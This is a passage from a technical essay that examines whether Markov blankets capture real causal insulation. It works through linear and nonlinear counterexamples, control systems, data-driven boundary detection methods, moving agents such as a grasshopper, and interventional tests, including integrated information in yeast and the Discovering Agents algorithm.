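Given b, the covariance of e and v is 0.25 − (0.5 × 0.875)/1.5, or about −0.042. Dividing by the conditional standard deviations gives a partial correlation of about −0.04, so b does not screen off e from v even though insulation is perfect.

The negative sign comes from the delay. Suppose that e is high for a given current value of b. Since b follows e, b has probably been rising. The inside follows past values of b, so it is probably still low.

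The effect in this example is small, about 0.001 bits, and a researcher would need some 2,600 independent snapshots before the partial correlation exceeded two standard errors. The effect depends heavily on the coupling strength c, since the conditional covariance is −c⁴/(16 + 8c²). At c = 0.1 it is too small to measure, while for very strong couplings the partial correlation approaches −0.58.

The dependence is larger if the boundary drives both sides, e ← b → v. Both e and v average over the recent past of b, and the present value of b gives only partial information about that past. At strength 1, the partial correlation between e and v is 0.20. Deleting the two arrows into b from the symmetric system leaves e ← b → v with strength 1/2, and the partial correlation rises from 0 to 0.06. This contradicts a remark by Hipólito and colleagues that a system can lose its blanket by gaining couplings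 but not by losing them.

The opposite combination is just as easy to build. In the system

de = (−e + v) dt + noise
db = (−b + e/2 + v/2) dt + noise
dv = (−v + b − e) dt + noise

the inside and the outside act on each other directly. If an experimenter holds b fixed and raises e by 1, the average of v falls by 1. Yet the covariances are exactly those of the symmetric system, so b still screens off v from e, and no number of snapshots could distinguish the two. The direct influence only makes the system circulate among states that are equally probable, which leaves the probabilities themselves unchanged. Physicists call this kind of motion solenoidal. Da Costa and colleagues describe it by an antisymmetric matrix Q, which one can choose freely without altering the steady state.

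| Couplings | Direct influence between e and v | Partial correlation of e and v given b |
|---|---|---|
| e and b, b and v, strength 1/2 both ways | none | 0 |
| e → b → v, strength 1 | none | −0.04 |
| e ← b → v, strength 1 | none | 0.20 |
| Circulating system | strength 1 both ways | 0 |

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that the literature had used two definitions of a Markov blanket without establishing how they were related. Friston's 2013 paper defines the blanket by missing couplings, while later papers define it by conditional independence in the steady state. Biehl and colleagues use linear counterexamples to show that neither property implies the other.

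Some of those later papers also assume that there is no solenoidal coupling between the blocks of the system. Biehl and colleagues show that when this assumption is combined with the missing couplings, the "sensory" part of the boundary can no longer influence the inside directly, and the "active" part can no longer influence the outside directly. The four parts then form a chain from the outside through the sensory and active parts to the inside, so it is doubtful whether the words "sensory" and "active" still fit.

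A boundary with separate channels does not solve the problem by itself. Take the cycle E → P → V → A → E, in which the outside rings the bell and the sound of barking reaches the street. If all four arrows have the same strength, below 1, P and A together screen off V from E exactly, because J then commutes with its transpose. The inverse covariance matrix is therefore −(J + Jᵀ)/2, which has a zero between V and E. But if the arrow from the street to the bell (E → P) has strength 1 and the other three have strength 1/2, the partial correlation between V and E given P and A is about −0.016.

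*Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions* (Boege, Drton and colleagues, 2024) proves that such dependence on exact strengths is unavoidable. Its theorem covers systems in which each variable drifts according to its own value and those of certain others, and receives independent noise. The theorem identifies every conditional independence that holds in the steady state whatever the strengths and shapes of the influences. If V, B and E cover all the variables, it implies that missing couplings guarantee screening off only when no chain of couplings connects V with E, not even one through B. The pattern of couplings alone therefore never guarantees screening off by a boundary that interacts with both sides. This agrees with the condition Niemiro conjectured for steady states.

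Boege and colleagues also explain where the rule for acyclic graphs breaks down. In a one-way system, each covariance is a sum over treks, which are pairs of directed paths that start from the same variable. With the decay and noise used above, a trek with ℓ arrows on one branch and r on the other contributes

(1/2)^(ℓ+r) × (ℓ+r)!/(ℓ! r!) × the product of its coupling strengths.

The factorials count the orders in which the steps along the two branches can alternate. This factor stops the covariances from cancelling once b is known, and it is absent from the corresponding rule for static linear models.

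### Systems far from equilibrium

Aguilera and colleagues asked how common exact blankets are among linear systems with weak couplings. They wrote J as −I + C, where C contains the couplings, and expanded the inverse covariance matrix in powers of C. The entry between the inside and the outside is zero to first order, so very weak couplings give an approximate blanket. At second order, if the noise has unit size, each boundary variable that acts on the inside with strength c₁ and on the outside with strength c₂ contributes −c₁c₂/4. This is the dependence found in e ← b → v. This contribution vanishes if the influence runs around a loop, as in the house with separate P and A, but stronger couplings generally add further terms.

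They conclude that exact blankets need couplings that either happen to cancel or are equally strong in both directions. Living things seldom have equally strong couplings, because they take in matter and energy differently from how they release them. This conclusion applies only to exact blankets. With couplings of 0.1, the second-order contribution of one boundary variable is only 0.0025, which many applications could ignore.

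Equal couplings are special because they let a system reach thermodynamic equilibrium, where every change happens as often as its reverse. The probability of a state s is then proportional to exp(−βU(s)), where U is the energy and β the inverse temperature. If the inside v and the outside e are not directly coupled, the energy is a sum U₁(v,b) + U₂(b,e), where b is the boundary. The exponential then splits into a function of v and b times a function of b and e, which means that the boundary screens off the inside from the outside. This argument also works for nonlinear systems, but it assumes equilibrium, and living things are not at equilibrium.

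Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, studied two nonlinear systems that are not at equilibrium. One is a pair of Lorenz systems with three variables each. One variable of each system is coupled to its counterpart in the other, and these two variables form the boundary. In 2021 Friston and others had reported a blanket in this model after replacing its actual distribution with a normal one, which removes all dependence except linear dependence between pairs of variables.

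Aguilera and colleagues instead ran 10 million trajectories from random starting points, divided the range of each of the six variables into 25 bins and estimated the conditional mutual information from the counts. The estimate was clearly positive. The bins make about 244 million cells, about 24 for every trajectory, and data this sparse can make conditionally independent variables look dependent. But the same procedure gave a value near zero for two uncoupled Lorenz systems, so sparse data are unlikely to explain the result. The paper adds that the 2021 study had claimed a blanket only for the approximation.

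The other system is an Ising network of six spins, each either +1 or −1. At every step, one spin takes a new value, with probabilities that depend on a weighted sum of the spins that act on it. Aguilera and colleagues drew random weights for 10,000 networks, with no coupling between the inside and the outside. They could calculate the steady-state distribution exactly, without sampling error, because six spins have only 64 joint states.

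When all the couplings were equal, the network reached equilibrium and the conditional mutual information was zero. With random couplings it was positive, and it was especially large near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour. It also tended to grow with entropy production, a measure of how easily one could tell a film of the network from the same film played backwards.

This result is a correlation, and distance from equilibrium does not always destroy screening off. The four-part loop with equal arrows is permanently out of equilibrium, because influence circulates in only one direction, but it still has an exact blanket. Equilibrium guarantees screening off regardless of the arrows' particular strengths.

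### The argument from size

Friston replied to the linear study in 2022. According to Aguilera and colleagues, he dismissed its conclusions, arguing that linear dynamics and equilibrium describe living systems poorly and that the free energy principle is about systems out of equilibrium. This objection does not apply to the Ising networks, which are nonlinear and lost their blankets when they left equilibrium.

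Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that missing couplings do not guarantee a blanket and work out what else a system needs. (Heins also took part in the study of the Lorenz and Ising systems.) In a linear system J = (Q − Γ)H, where H is the inverse covariance matrix. If the inside has no direct effect on the outside, then b screens off v from e exactly when

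Σ Q_ei H_iv = 0,

where the sum runs over every variable i outside the block e. Each product combines a solenoidal link from the outside to some variable with a statistical link from that variable to the inside. Without solenoidal links between different variables, the sum is zero and the blanket is certain.

Heins and Da Costa then consider large systems. If solenoidal and statistical links are both local, most of the entries Q_ei and H_iv are zero. The few nonzero entries will rarely share the same variable i, so the sum vanishes with a probability that approaches 1 as the system grows. In a nonlinear system, the result also requires that the solenoidal coupling between two variables not depend on a third. They expect this to hold for particles or animals that interact only with their neighbours, but leave checking it to future work.

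*On Bayesian mechanics* (2023) draws a stronger conclusion from this work, arguing that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets in the appropriate sense. It also argues that, in a very general class of systems, the probability of finding at least an approximate blanket tends to 1 as the number of variables grows.

This argument assumes that statistical dependence is local, which is close to what it is supposed to establish. Heins and Da Costa themselves say that whether this assumption is fair depends on what one already believes about real systems. A second difficulty is that a high probability for a typical pair of variables may not apply to the pairs that matter. For example, 1,000 separate copies of e ← b → v with strength 1 contain 3,000 variables and almost 4.5 million pairs that are not directly coupled. Only 1,000 of these pairs are dependent given all the other variables,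 so a pair chosen at random is conditionally independent with a probability of more than 99.97%. Yet none of the 1,000 boundaries screens off its inside from its outside, and the partial correlation across each is 0.20, the same as in a single copy. The parts that face each other across a membrane are likely to be such exceptions because they interact with the same piece of it.

Simulations have not established how real membranes behave. The Lorenz and Ising models have six variables each, and Aguilera and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis on larger models. A convincing test would measure dependence between neighbouring parts on opposite sides of a boundary rather than between randomly chosen parts.

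### Blankets over whole histories

Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl proposed a different solution in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, a 2022 commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues. They argue that there is rarely reason to expect the boundary's present state to screen off the inside from the outside, but its whole history does so under mild assumptions.

The proof is short if time moves in steps. Suppose that the inside and A change in response to v, a and p, that the outside and P change in response to e, a and p, and that the randomness in the two halves is independent. The probability of a complete history is then a product over all the steps of

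P(v′,a′ | v,a,p) × P(e′,p′ | e,a,p).

Given the histories of a and p, the first factor depends only on the inside's history and the second only on the outside's. If the starting states of the two sides are independent given the starting state of the boundary, the whole product separates into one factor for each side, so the histories of V and E are conditionally independent. The argument does not require weak couplings, linearity, equilibrium or a large number of variables.

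Critch's definition gives the same two factors when infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. A perfect boundary in his sense therefore also screens off the inside, provided the randomness on the two sides is independent and the observer knows the boundary's entire past.

The division into A and P is essential. In the symmetric three-variable system, both sides act on the single variable b, and its present value screens them off exactly. But an observer who also knows the past of b has, in effect, a long record of noisy measurements of e + v. If she then learns that e is high, she should lower her estimate of v, and the partial correlation is about −0.05. Knowing the past of b makes the two sides dependent for the same reason that hearing the smoke alarm made the kitchen and the street dependent.

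Aguilera and colleagues mention that some newer versions of the free energy principle also refer to how the blanket develops over time, or to paths instead of a steady state. These versions avoid the counterexamples above, but they are harder to test. A history contains many more variables than a snapshot, and sometimes no history is available. Boege and colleagues note that measuring a cell can destroy it, leaving researchers with one observation of each cell.

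### Control that hides an influence

In the models so far, feedback mostly created dependence where there was no bypass. A thermostat can do the opposite and remove nearly every sign of a large one. Let e be the outdoor temperature measured from its average, v the room temperature measured from the thermostat's setting, and b the output of the heater measured from its average, in degrees that it would eventually add to the room. The walls leak, and the heater's controller responds only to the room:

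dv = (−v + e + b) dt + noise
db = −v dt

Time is in hours. The controller keeps turning the heater up while the room is too cold and down while it is too warm. Engineers call this integral control because b is the accumulated error.

Suppose that each house has its own constant outdoor temperature e, and that an observer takes one reading from each of many houses after they have settled. The heater output b can settle only if the room temperature v averages zero, so b must average −e. The remaining fluctuations come from indoor noise and are the same in every climate, so v is independent of e. It is also uncorrelated with b, because the variance of b in any one climate changes at a rate of −2 times its covariance with v, and that rate is zero in the steady state. If the noise is normally distributed, v is independent of e and b together.

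So I(V;E | B) = 0, and the heater meets the conditional independence definition of a boundary between the room and the weather. But if somebody disconnects the controller and fixes the heater's output, each one-degree change outdoors changes the indoor temperature by one degree. The weather was always acting on the room through the walls, and the heater was cancelling the effect.

The correlations in this model are almost the reverse of the causal links. If outdoor temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and room temperatures have one of 0.5, the correlation between the weather and the heater is −0.995, although the controller does not measure the weather. Room temperature has zero correlation with both the weather and the heater, although the weather acts directly on the room, and the room and the heater act directly on each other.

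Richard Kennaway described this pattern in *When causation does not imply correlation*, a paper on control systems that first appeared in 2015. He argues that such systems continue to violate faithfulness when their parameters change. In the thermostat, the correlations of v with e and b stay at zero whether the controller reacts quickly or slowly. In the leaky wall with a meter, by contrast, the slightest change in a coefficient brought the dependence back. Kennaway concludes that causal analysis methods that assume faithfulness do not apply to control systems.

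The exact zero is robust, but it requires a controller that accumulates error without discounting any of it. Many simpler controllers set the heater in proportion to the present error. If the heater supplies nine degrees of warmth for every degree of error, the room's temperature still changes by a tenth as much as the outdoor temperature, and enough data would reveal this dependence.

Tineke Blom and Joris Mooij study a broader class of such systems in *Causality and Independence in Perfectly Adapted Dynamical Systems* (2021). A variable adapts perfectly if it responds to a lasting change in its surroundings and then returns to its old value. In the thermostat model, if the outdoor temperature suddenly drops by one degree and stays there, the room cools by about 0.55 degrees within an hour and a quarter and later recovers completely, so an experimenter who measures the room temperature the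 next day will find no effect. Blom and Mooij give conditions for recognising perfect adaptation from a system's equations and for testing for it in experimental data taken at equilibrium. They apply the method to a model of a protein signalling pathway and to real protein measurements, and show that perfect adaptation can lead causal discovery algorithms to draw arrows in the wrong direction.

Real weather varies, which gives an observer a chance to detect its effect on the room. Suppose that it changes over about 100 hours, with the same spread as before, so that the controller always lags slightly behind. The correlation between the outdoor and room temperatures is still only 0.07, compared with 0.99 in a house without a thermostat, so someone who recorded only these two temperatures could easily conclude that the walls were well insulated. Given the heater's output, however, the partial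 correlation is 0.41, so recording that output reveals most of the dependence that the room temperature alone hides.

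## Boundaries inferred from recorded data

In the models so far, each variable was already assigned to the inside, the boundary or the outside. A researcher with recordings of a real cell or a large simulation may have thousands of unlabelled variables and no way to intervene on any of them. Several methods try to infer the boundary from the recordings. In some, the researcher specifies where the inside ends, and the method works out how it interacts with the rest. Others choose the inside as well.

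### Grouping pasts that predict the same future

In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) start with a system already divided into two parts. They wanted an alternative to screening off at a single moment, partly because that definition leaves no room for memory. If the boundary's present state screens off V from E, then I(V;E) cannot be larger than I(V;B). A dog that remembers where a visitor buried a bone yesterday breaks this rule, because its memory contains information about the street that neither the bell nor the barking carries today.

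Their method works on whole pasts. Suppose that a record lists, minute by minute, whether the street contains a visitor on the step, a passing car or nothing, and whether the dog is barking. The researcher takes two possible pasts of the street, e₁ and e₂, and puts them in the same group if

P(v′ | e₁, v) = P(v′ | e₂, v)

for every past v of the house and every next state v′. The group that contains the street's actual past is the sensory variable, P. She then swaps the roles and groups the pasts of the house by what they predict about the street, which gives the active variable, A. Together, P and A form the causal blanket.

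If the dog reacts to the bell a minute later and nothing else affects the dog, it barks 73% of the time after a minute with a visitor on the step and 13.5% of the time after any other minute. Pasts that end with a visitor therefore form one group, and all other pasts form another. Cars and earlier visitors don't affect the grouping because they don't change the forecast. The researcher has recovered what the bell transmits without recording the bell. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, applied the same kind of grouping to the environment's present states. Rosas and colleagues extend it to pasts, so it also works for systems that have long memories or never reach a steady state.

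They prove that every two-part process has exactly one causal blanket, apart from the names of the groups. If no two pasts of the street give the same forecasts, each past forms its own group and P is the street's entire history. If the street does not help to predict the house at all, all its pasts fall into one group and P never changes. The method therefore produces a causal blanket whether the two parts are a house and a street, or half a cloud plus a park bench and the rest of the world, so finding one is no evidence that the researcher divided the system in a sensible place.

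The word "causal" comes from computational mechanics, a field that calls such groups of pasts "causal states". Rosas and colleagues warn that if part of the system is unobserved, the word has only the economist Clive Granger's meaning, in which one series "causes" another if its past improves forecasts of the other. When the two lamps both respond to a long-lasting darkness that nobody records, the causal blanket has a sensory variable with several states, even though switching the street lamp by hand would not affect the hall lamp.

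A causal blanket can also miss real influence. Given the inside's past, the information that P provides about the inside's next state equals the transfer entropy from the outside, so the blanket misses whatever transfer entropy misses. For the two blinking lamps, one group on each side is enough, so the blanket carries no information even though each lamp copies the other.

Since every division has a causal blanket, Rosas and colleagues need a way to grade them. They use integrated information, which measures how far the real process is from the closest one in which each part develops from its own past alone. It splits into

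φ = I(V′;E′ | both pasts) + T(A → E) + T(P → V).

The causal blanket accounts for the two transfer entropies. It does not account for the remaining term, which is the dependence between the next states of the two sides that neither side's past explains. If this term is always zero, the histories of the inside and the outside are conditionally independent given the history of the blanket.

Two of the earlier mechanisms have the same φ, 1 bit, but it divides differently. When a button in the street toggles the hall lamp, the whole bit is transfer entropy from the button to the lamp, and the blanket carries all of it. When a fresh coin toss each minute switches two lamps both on or both off, the transfer entropies are zero, so the blanket carries none of the bit and all of it is unexplained. The split is therefore more informative than the total, and Rosas and colleagues suggest using the unexplained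 term to measure how badly a division fits. But they note that this term can also result from recording too seldom. If the record has one entry per hour, a visitor, the bell and the barking all fall into the same entry, and an influence that passed through the bell is counted as unexplained.

### Letting an algorithm choose the inside

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) try to find the inside as well as the boundary. They look for the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system. Checking every possible set of variables would take far too long and would yield too many blankets to choose from, since every small element of a physical system has one.

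Beck and Ramstead's model has three small groups of hidden variables, for the outside, the boundary and the inside. The next values of these variables are a linear function of the present ones plus noise, and the coefficients that would link the inside directly to the outside are fixed at zero. Each recorded element, such as a particle, has a label at each moment that determines which of the three groups produces its measurements. Labels can change, so matter can enter and leave an object, but an element has to pass through the boundary on the way. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels, the hidden variables and the coefficients. They ran it at least ten times on each test system and kept the run with the best score. The score improves with a closer fit and worsens with added complexity.

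| Test system | Inside | Boundary | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | the moving balls, on either side | balls moving briefly during a collision | the balls at rest |
| Newton's cradle, second most common result | the moving ball on one side | the balls at rest | the moving ball on the other side |
| Burning fuse | the flame | its front and back edges | burned and unburned fuse |
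| Lorenz system | the point while it circles one lobe | the point while it crosses over | the point while it circles the other lobe |

The fuse is the most impressive case. Friston had denied in 2013 that a candle flame has a Markov blanket, but the algorithm tracked a flame along the fuse until it went out. It learned from 200 simulated flames, with the temperature, fuel and oxidizer recorded at 200 points. In a fourth simulation, particles formed something like a cell. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and used five: a disordered state, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus. Some of these are stages in the development of the same part.

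These labels often agree with what a person would see, but they do not establish insulation. Every run of the model assumes that the inside and outside have no direct link. If the real system has one, the algorithm can only attribute its effects to the boundary or to noise. In the Lorenz system, the inside and the outside are the same moving point at different times, so no experimenter could hold one fixed while changing the other. In the most common result for the cradle, no ball carries the boundary label most of the time, so an experimenter would usually have no boundary to hold fixed.

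Beck and Ramstead say the presence of a blanket indicates only a possible way to divide a system. They also say nobody should rely on this version of the algorithm for prediction. It treats every nonlinear effect as noise, and without new data its labels soon become equally probable.

The two results for the cradle show that one set of data can support different boundaries. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) uses this fact to adapt the algorithm to product design. The original algorithm finds the blanket that the data support best, and Possati adds a penalty for blankets that do not meet the designer's requirements. When the data are weak, the requirements mostly determine what kind of boundary the algorithm finds, and when the data are completely uninformative, they determine it alone. This suits a designer who wants a cup to hold water, but a biologist who wants to know where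 an organism ends would have to make sure that her own expectations did not determine the result in the same way.

### Tolerating leaks

Gunnar Zarncke, a systems architect who works on AI alignment, published a simpler method in December 2025 under the name Unsupervised Agent Discovery. It starts by discarding variables that hardly change and grouping the rest into clusters that share a lot of information. It then tests whether each cluster satisfies

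P(v′,e′ | v,a,p) = P(v′ | v,a,p) P(e′ | v,a,p),

which means that the next states of the inside and the outside are independent once the present inside and boundary are known. A cluster passes if the remaining dependence is below a chosen tolerance of ε bits. If the clusters fail, the method tries again with fewer of them. Finally it sorts the variables of each cluster into sensory, active and internal ones.

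Zarncke tested it on a simulation in which simple controllers act in a shared environment, and reported three problems. Agents that interacted or shared resources merged into one. Variables that rarely changed were misclassified unless the record was very long, and he altered the simulated agents to avoid this. Agents that behaved identically also counted as one. For example, solar panels in different places that respond to the sun in the same way form a single cluster and pass the test.

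The solar panels also share information because of a hidden common cause, the sun. Covering one panel would not affect the others. The variables that rarely change are like the seldom-used switch in the shed, whose 0.011 bits would fall within a tolerance of 0.02.

The test can miss even a bypass that is in constant use. If a button in the street toggles the hall lamp, and a fresh coin toss decides at each step whether the button is pressed, the next press is independent of the lamp's next state. The equation then holds even with ε set to zero. Critch's infiltration is 1 bit in this case, because it compares the present outside with the next inside.

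Zarncke does not claim that the method can yet find agents in real data. He points out that intervening on a simulation would reveal its causal structure. The Foresight Institute lists the work among its 2026 projects. One aim of the work is to give regulators a way to detect agents within AI systems without relying on what the designers say.

A tolerance in bits does not take into account how much dependence there was to remove. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, instead measures the strength of a blanket as a proportion,

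1 − I(V;E | B) / I(V;E),

and estimates it at each point in space. Samples close to the point count as the inside, those in a ring around it as the boundary, and those further away as the outside. For the two lamps that follow the darkness, a door with its own daylight sensor scores 0.72, since it reduces the shared information from 0.32 bits to 0.09.

As a test of insulation, this measure has the same faults as screening off. The ordinary house scores 1, but so does the exact sensor, where the dog smells every visitor and ignores the bell. The smoke alarm insulates the kitchen from the street perfectly, but the kitchen and street share no information until an observer hears the alarm, so the denominator is zero. Possati adds a tiny constant to the denominator and restricts the estimates to between 0.001 and 0.999, which gives the alarm the lowest possible score. He presents the measure as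 a modelling tool, not as a real property of physical space.

### Agents that move

All these methods assume that we can say which variables make up the boundary. In November 2023, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published an argument, credited to Sam Eisenstat, that this is impossible for most agents. *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* describes a causal graph of the physical world, with a variable for each small region of space at each moment. A Markov blanket is a set of these variables. If an agent stays still or moves along a predictable path, we can select the regions around it at each moment. But almost anything we would call an agent changes its path in response to events.

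*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates this with a grasshopper that may jump in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. No single set contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else, because a set that includes both landing places includes empty air in one of them, and a set limited to the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be loses the grasshopper when it jumps.

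Demski argues that waiting to see which way the grasshopper jumps doesn't solve the problem, because a Markov blanket is a feature of the probabilistic model before anyone learns the values of its variables. Once we know every value, there is nothing left to predict, so any set of variables screens off any other. We could build a model with one variable for the grasshopper's state wherever it goes, but that would require finding the grasshopper before looking for its boundary.

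A thesis by Martin Biehl, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), had made a similar point about the gliders in another cellular automaton, the Game of Life. A set of variables can follow a moving glider by including different cells at different times, but the set is the same in every run, while a glider may take another route in another run or never appear. Biehl therefore defines entities as patterns, meaning particular values of particular variables over time. Biehl and Polani show how such a pattern can have perceptions. They hold the pattern's past fixed and group its possible surroundings by how they influence what it does next. This approach still requires someone to decide which patterns count as entities.

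John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A set of variables that cuts the graph in two is only one kind, which Wentworth called a structural Markov blanket. A blanket can be any random variable that makes two parts of the world independent, including a complicated function of many regions. For example, the temperature of the grasshopper's skin is one number, even though the region that determines it changes as the grasshopper moves.

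Wentworth then objected to his own reply, saying that it seems we must already know where the agent is to know which function to use. Demski disagreed, because someone can know that the temperature, lighting and so on at the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. But he accepted Wentworth's main point and marked his original post as no longer endorsed.

But he saw a drawback. A structural blanket has causal properties because it consists of variables in a causal graph, while an arbitrary function of the world may have none. Demski's post was mainly about Critch's proposal, which needs the boundary to have inputs and outputs. It is hard to say what those would be if the blanket has no connection to a causal graph.

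For example, someone could set a grasshopper's skin temperature to 30 degrees by warming the air around it or by carrying it to a sunny stone. The skin temperature is the same in both cases, but on the stone the grasshopper also sees different things and may behave differently. The intervention do(skin temperature = 30) therefore has no definite result, and neither does a test of insulation that holds skin temperature fixed.

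One participant in the discussion suggested fixing this by relating interventions on the high-level variables to interventions on the low-level ones. The idea comes from work by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017, and *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* illustrates it with cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets can produce the same total with different results, so an intervention on total cholesterol is ambiguous. Intervening on LDL and HDL separately avoids this ambiguity, at least for predicting heart disease.

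The condition, as *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* puts it, is that intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result into high-level terms must give the same probabilities as translating first and then making the matching high-level intervention. Each high-level intervention must also correspond to something that a person could do at the lower level. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found this too permissive because a suitable choice of probabilities for the background factors can hide differences between the models. Their stricter definitions prevent this and also take into account interventions that are not on a list agreed in advance.

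For the grasshopper, the remedy probably means adding light, pressure and chemical contact to the description of its skin until it no longer matters how a given state is produced. Insulation would then have a clear meaning even though the boundary moves. But checking the condition requires a causal model of the lower level or experiments on it, and the recordings used to infer the boundary cannot provide either.

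### When the recorded conditions change

A boundary inferred from recorded data can help with prediction as long as conditions stay the same. If a street lamp is on, we can predict that the hall lamp is on too, but only while both lamps turn on when it gets dark. If the council rewires the street lamp to stay on all day, it no longer predicts the hall lamp, even though nothing in the house has changed.

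*Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) deals with records in which such changes have already happened. Its method uses Markov blankets to work out which moments belong to the same regime, a period with constant causal mechanisms, and then finds a causal graph for each regime. It worked on synthetic data and on data from monitoring computer systems, though the experiments covered only linear relationships and two or three regimes. Moments close to a change were hard to assign to a regime. Fitting one blanket to the whole record would give a mixture that might describe none of the regimes.

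To conclude anything about influence, she needs assumptions that she cannot confirm from the record, as the causal hierarchy theorem implies. As with infiltration, the record has to include every common cause and every relevant combination of states, with measurements frequent enough to show each step. If the boundary consists of labels or functions, she must also assume that holding it fixed has a definite meaning.

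Data recorded under varied conditions can replace some of these assumptions. Xiang concludes that the Markov blanket is the best set of predictors in a single environment, while the stable blanket is the best set for unseen environments. As the number of interventions in the data grows, the Markov blanket converges to the stable blanket. A record of a system under many interventions is therefore much better evidence about its boundary than an equally long record of the system left alone.

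## Boundaries tested by intervention

To test a boundary for insulation, an experimenter holds it fixed, changes one side at random and watches the other side. In the house, she disconnects the doorbell button so that the bell stays silent. She then picks four of the next eight evenings at random, sends a visitor to the step on those four, and notes each evening whether the dog barks. Suppose it barks on exactly the four evenings with a visitor. If visitors made no difference, the dog would have barked on the same evenings whichever four she had picked. There are 70 ways to pick four evenings out of eight, so the chance of picking exactly those four would have been 1 in 70, or about 1.4%, a calculation known as a permutation test.

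Drawing lots breaks any link between the visits and other causes of barking. If she sent visitors only on warm evenings, the dog might bark because the windows were open.

A weak bypass takes longer to find. If a visitor raised the chance of barking from 10% to 20%, the experimenter would need about 200 evenings with a visitor and 200 without for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. She also has to repeat the test with the bell ringing, because some bypasses may work in only one state of the boundary. She has to repeat it with the street left alone too, because of cases like Niemiro's trains. To test outward insulation, she would make the dog bark and watch the street.

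### Causal borders in a yeast cell

A researcher can put a model into any state, including states it would never reach by itself. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017) does this with a model of how fission yeast controls its division. The model has nine proteins that activate or inhibit one another. Each is either present or absent, so there are 512 possible states. From its usual starting point, the model passes through nine states that match the phases of cell division. It ends in the same final state from 378 of the 512 starting points.

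In one experiment, they held a single protein at its final value throughout the run and counted the starting points again. The number rose for three proteins (Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1), stayed the same for SK, and fell for each of the others.

They used integrated information theory, which was developed as a theory of consciousness, to find borders. For a group of proteins in a given state, they calculated how each subset constrains the group's possible past and future states. They then cut the influence of one part of the group on the rest and measured how much of this structure was lost. The group's score, Φ, is the loss from the least damaging cut. If some cut does no damage, Φ is zero and the group is not a unified whole. A causal border surrounds any group whose Φ is a local maximum, which means roughly that adding or removing members would lower it.

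In the final state, the group of eight proteins that leaves out only SK had the highest score, 0.431. The three proteins from the first experiment formed a smaller group with a score of 0.090, and a group of six scored 0.001. The border around the eight proteins was present in all eight states of the cycle for which Φ is defined.

An observer could not have found this border by watching the cell cycle. Earlier researchers had identified a "backbone" of the network, the smallest set of connections that still produces the same nine states in the same order. The full network and the backbone therefore produce identical records of the normal cycle, but the eight proteins have a Φ of zero in the backbone. Critch's infiltration and exfiltration would not help either, since both are zero for any single fixed history.

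A causal border need not insulate what is inside it. SK lies outside the border and starts the cycle by acting directly on the proteins inside. Φ measures how much the members of a group depend on one another, with everything else held fixed as background, so a group can have a high Φ even when outside elements act on it freely. The model also has no cell membrane. Marshall and colleagues say that in a fuller model the membrane might lie outside the causal border and only provide good conditions for what is inside.

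The Φ scores are also in doubt. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* recalculated Φ for the group of three proteins and found 244 equally valid values, from 0.00 to 0.83. A value of zero would mean the group has no boundary. The analysis could not be applied to the two larger groups, but the paper predicts similar results for them.

### Finding agents by changing the rules

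*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to find out which part of a system makes decisions and what it is trying to achieve. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would charge a different price if its customers became more sensitive to prices. A rock blocking a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

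Their smallest example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right (D). Because of the ice, its position (X) matches its choice only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right in 90% of trials, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

A mouse that always goes right might want the cheese, or it might go right out of habit. To find out, an experimenter has to change the rules that connect the variables. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which describes the rule behind it. The mechanism for X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's policy. The experimenter keeps each change in place for many trials so the mouse can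 learn about it.

| Position matches choice | Cheese is on the right | Success by going right | Success by going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | left |

The algorithm first finds the arrows. For each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, it holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second responds. This is an insulation test in which the fixed variables serve as the boundary. The algorithm finds that D affects X and X affects U. It also finds that the policy responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, as the table shows.

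The next step separates goals from means. If the experimenter makes the cheese equally easy to get from any position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to reach the cheese. Its response to the cheese's location needs no such check, because nothing in the model depends on U. If the experimenter instead makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the cheese's location, so its earlier response was due to the consequences of its choice. The algorithm concludes that D is a decision and U is the goal behind it.

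Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm is correct under several assumptions. Agents must always find the best policy and break ties consistently. The experimenter must be able to impose any rule on any variable. Separate agents must also have separate goals. The algorithm identifies a human and a robot assistant that share a goal as a single agent.

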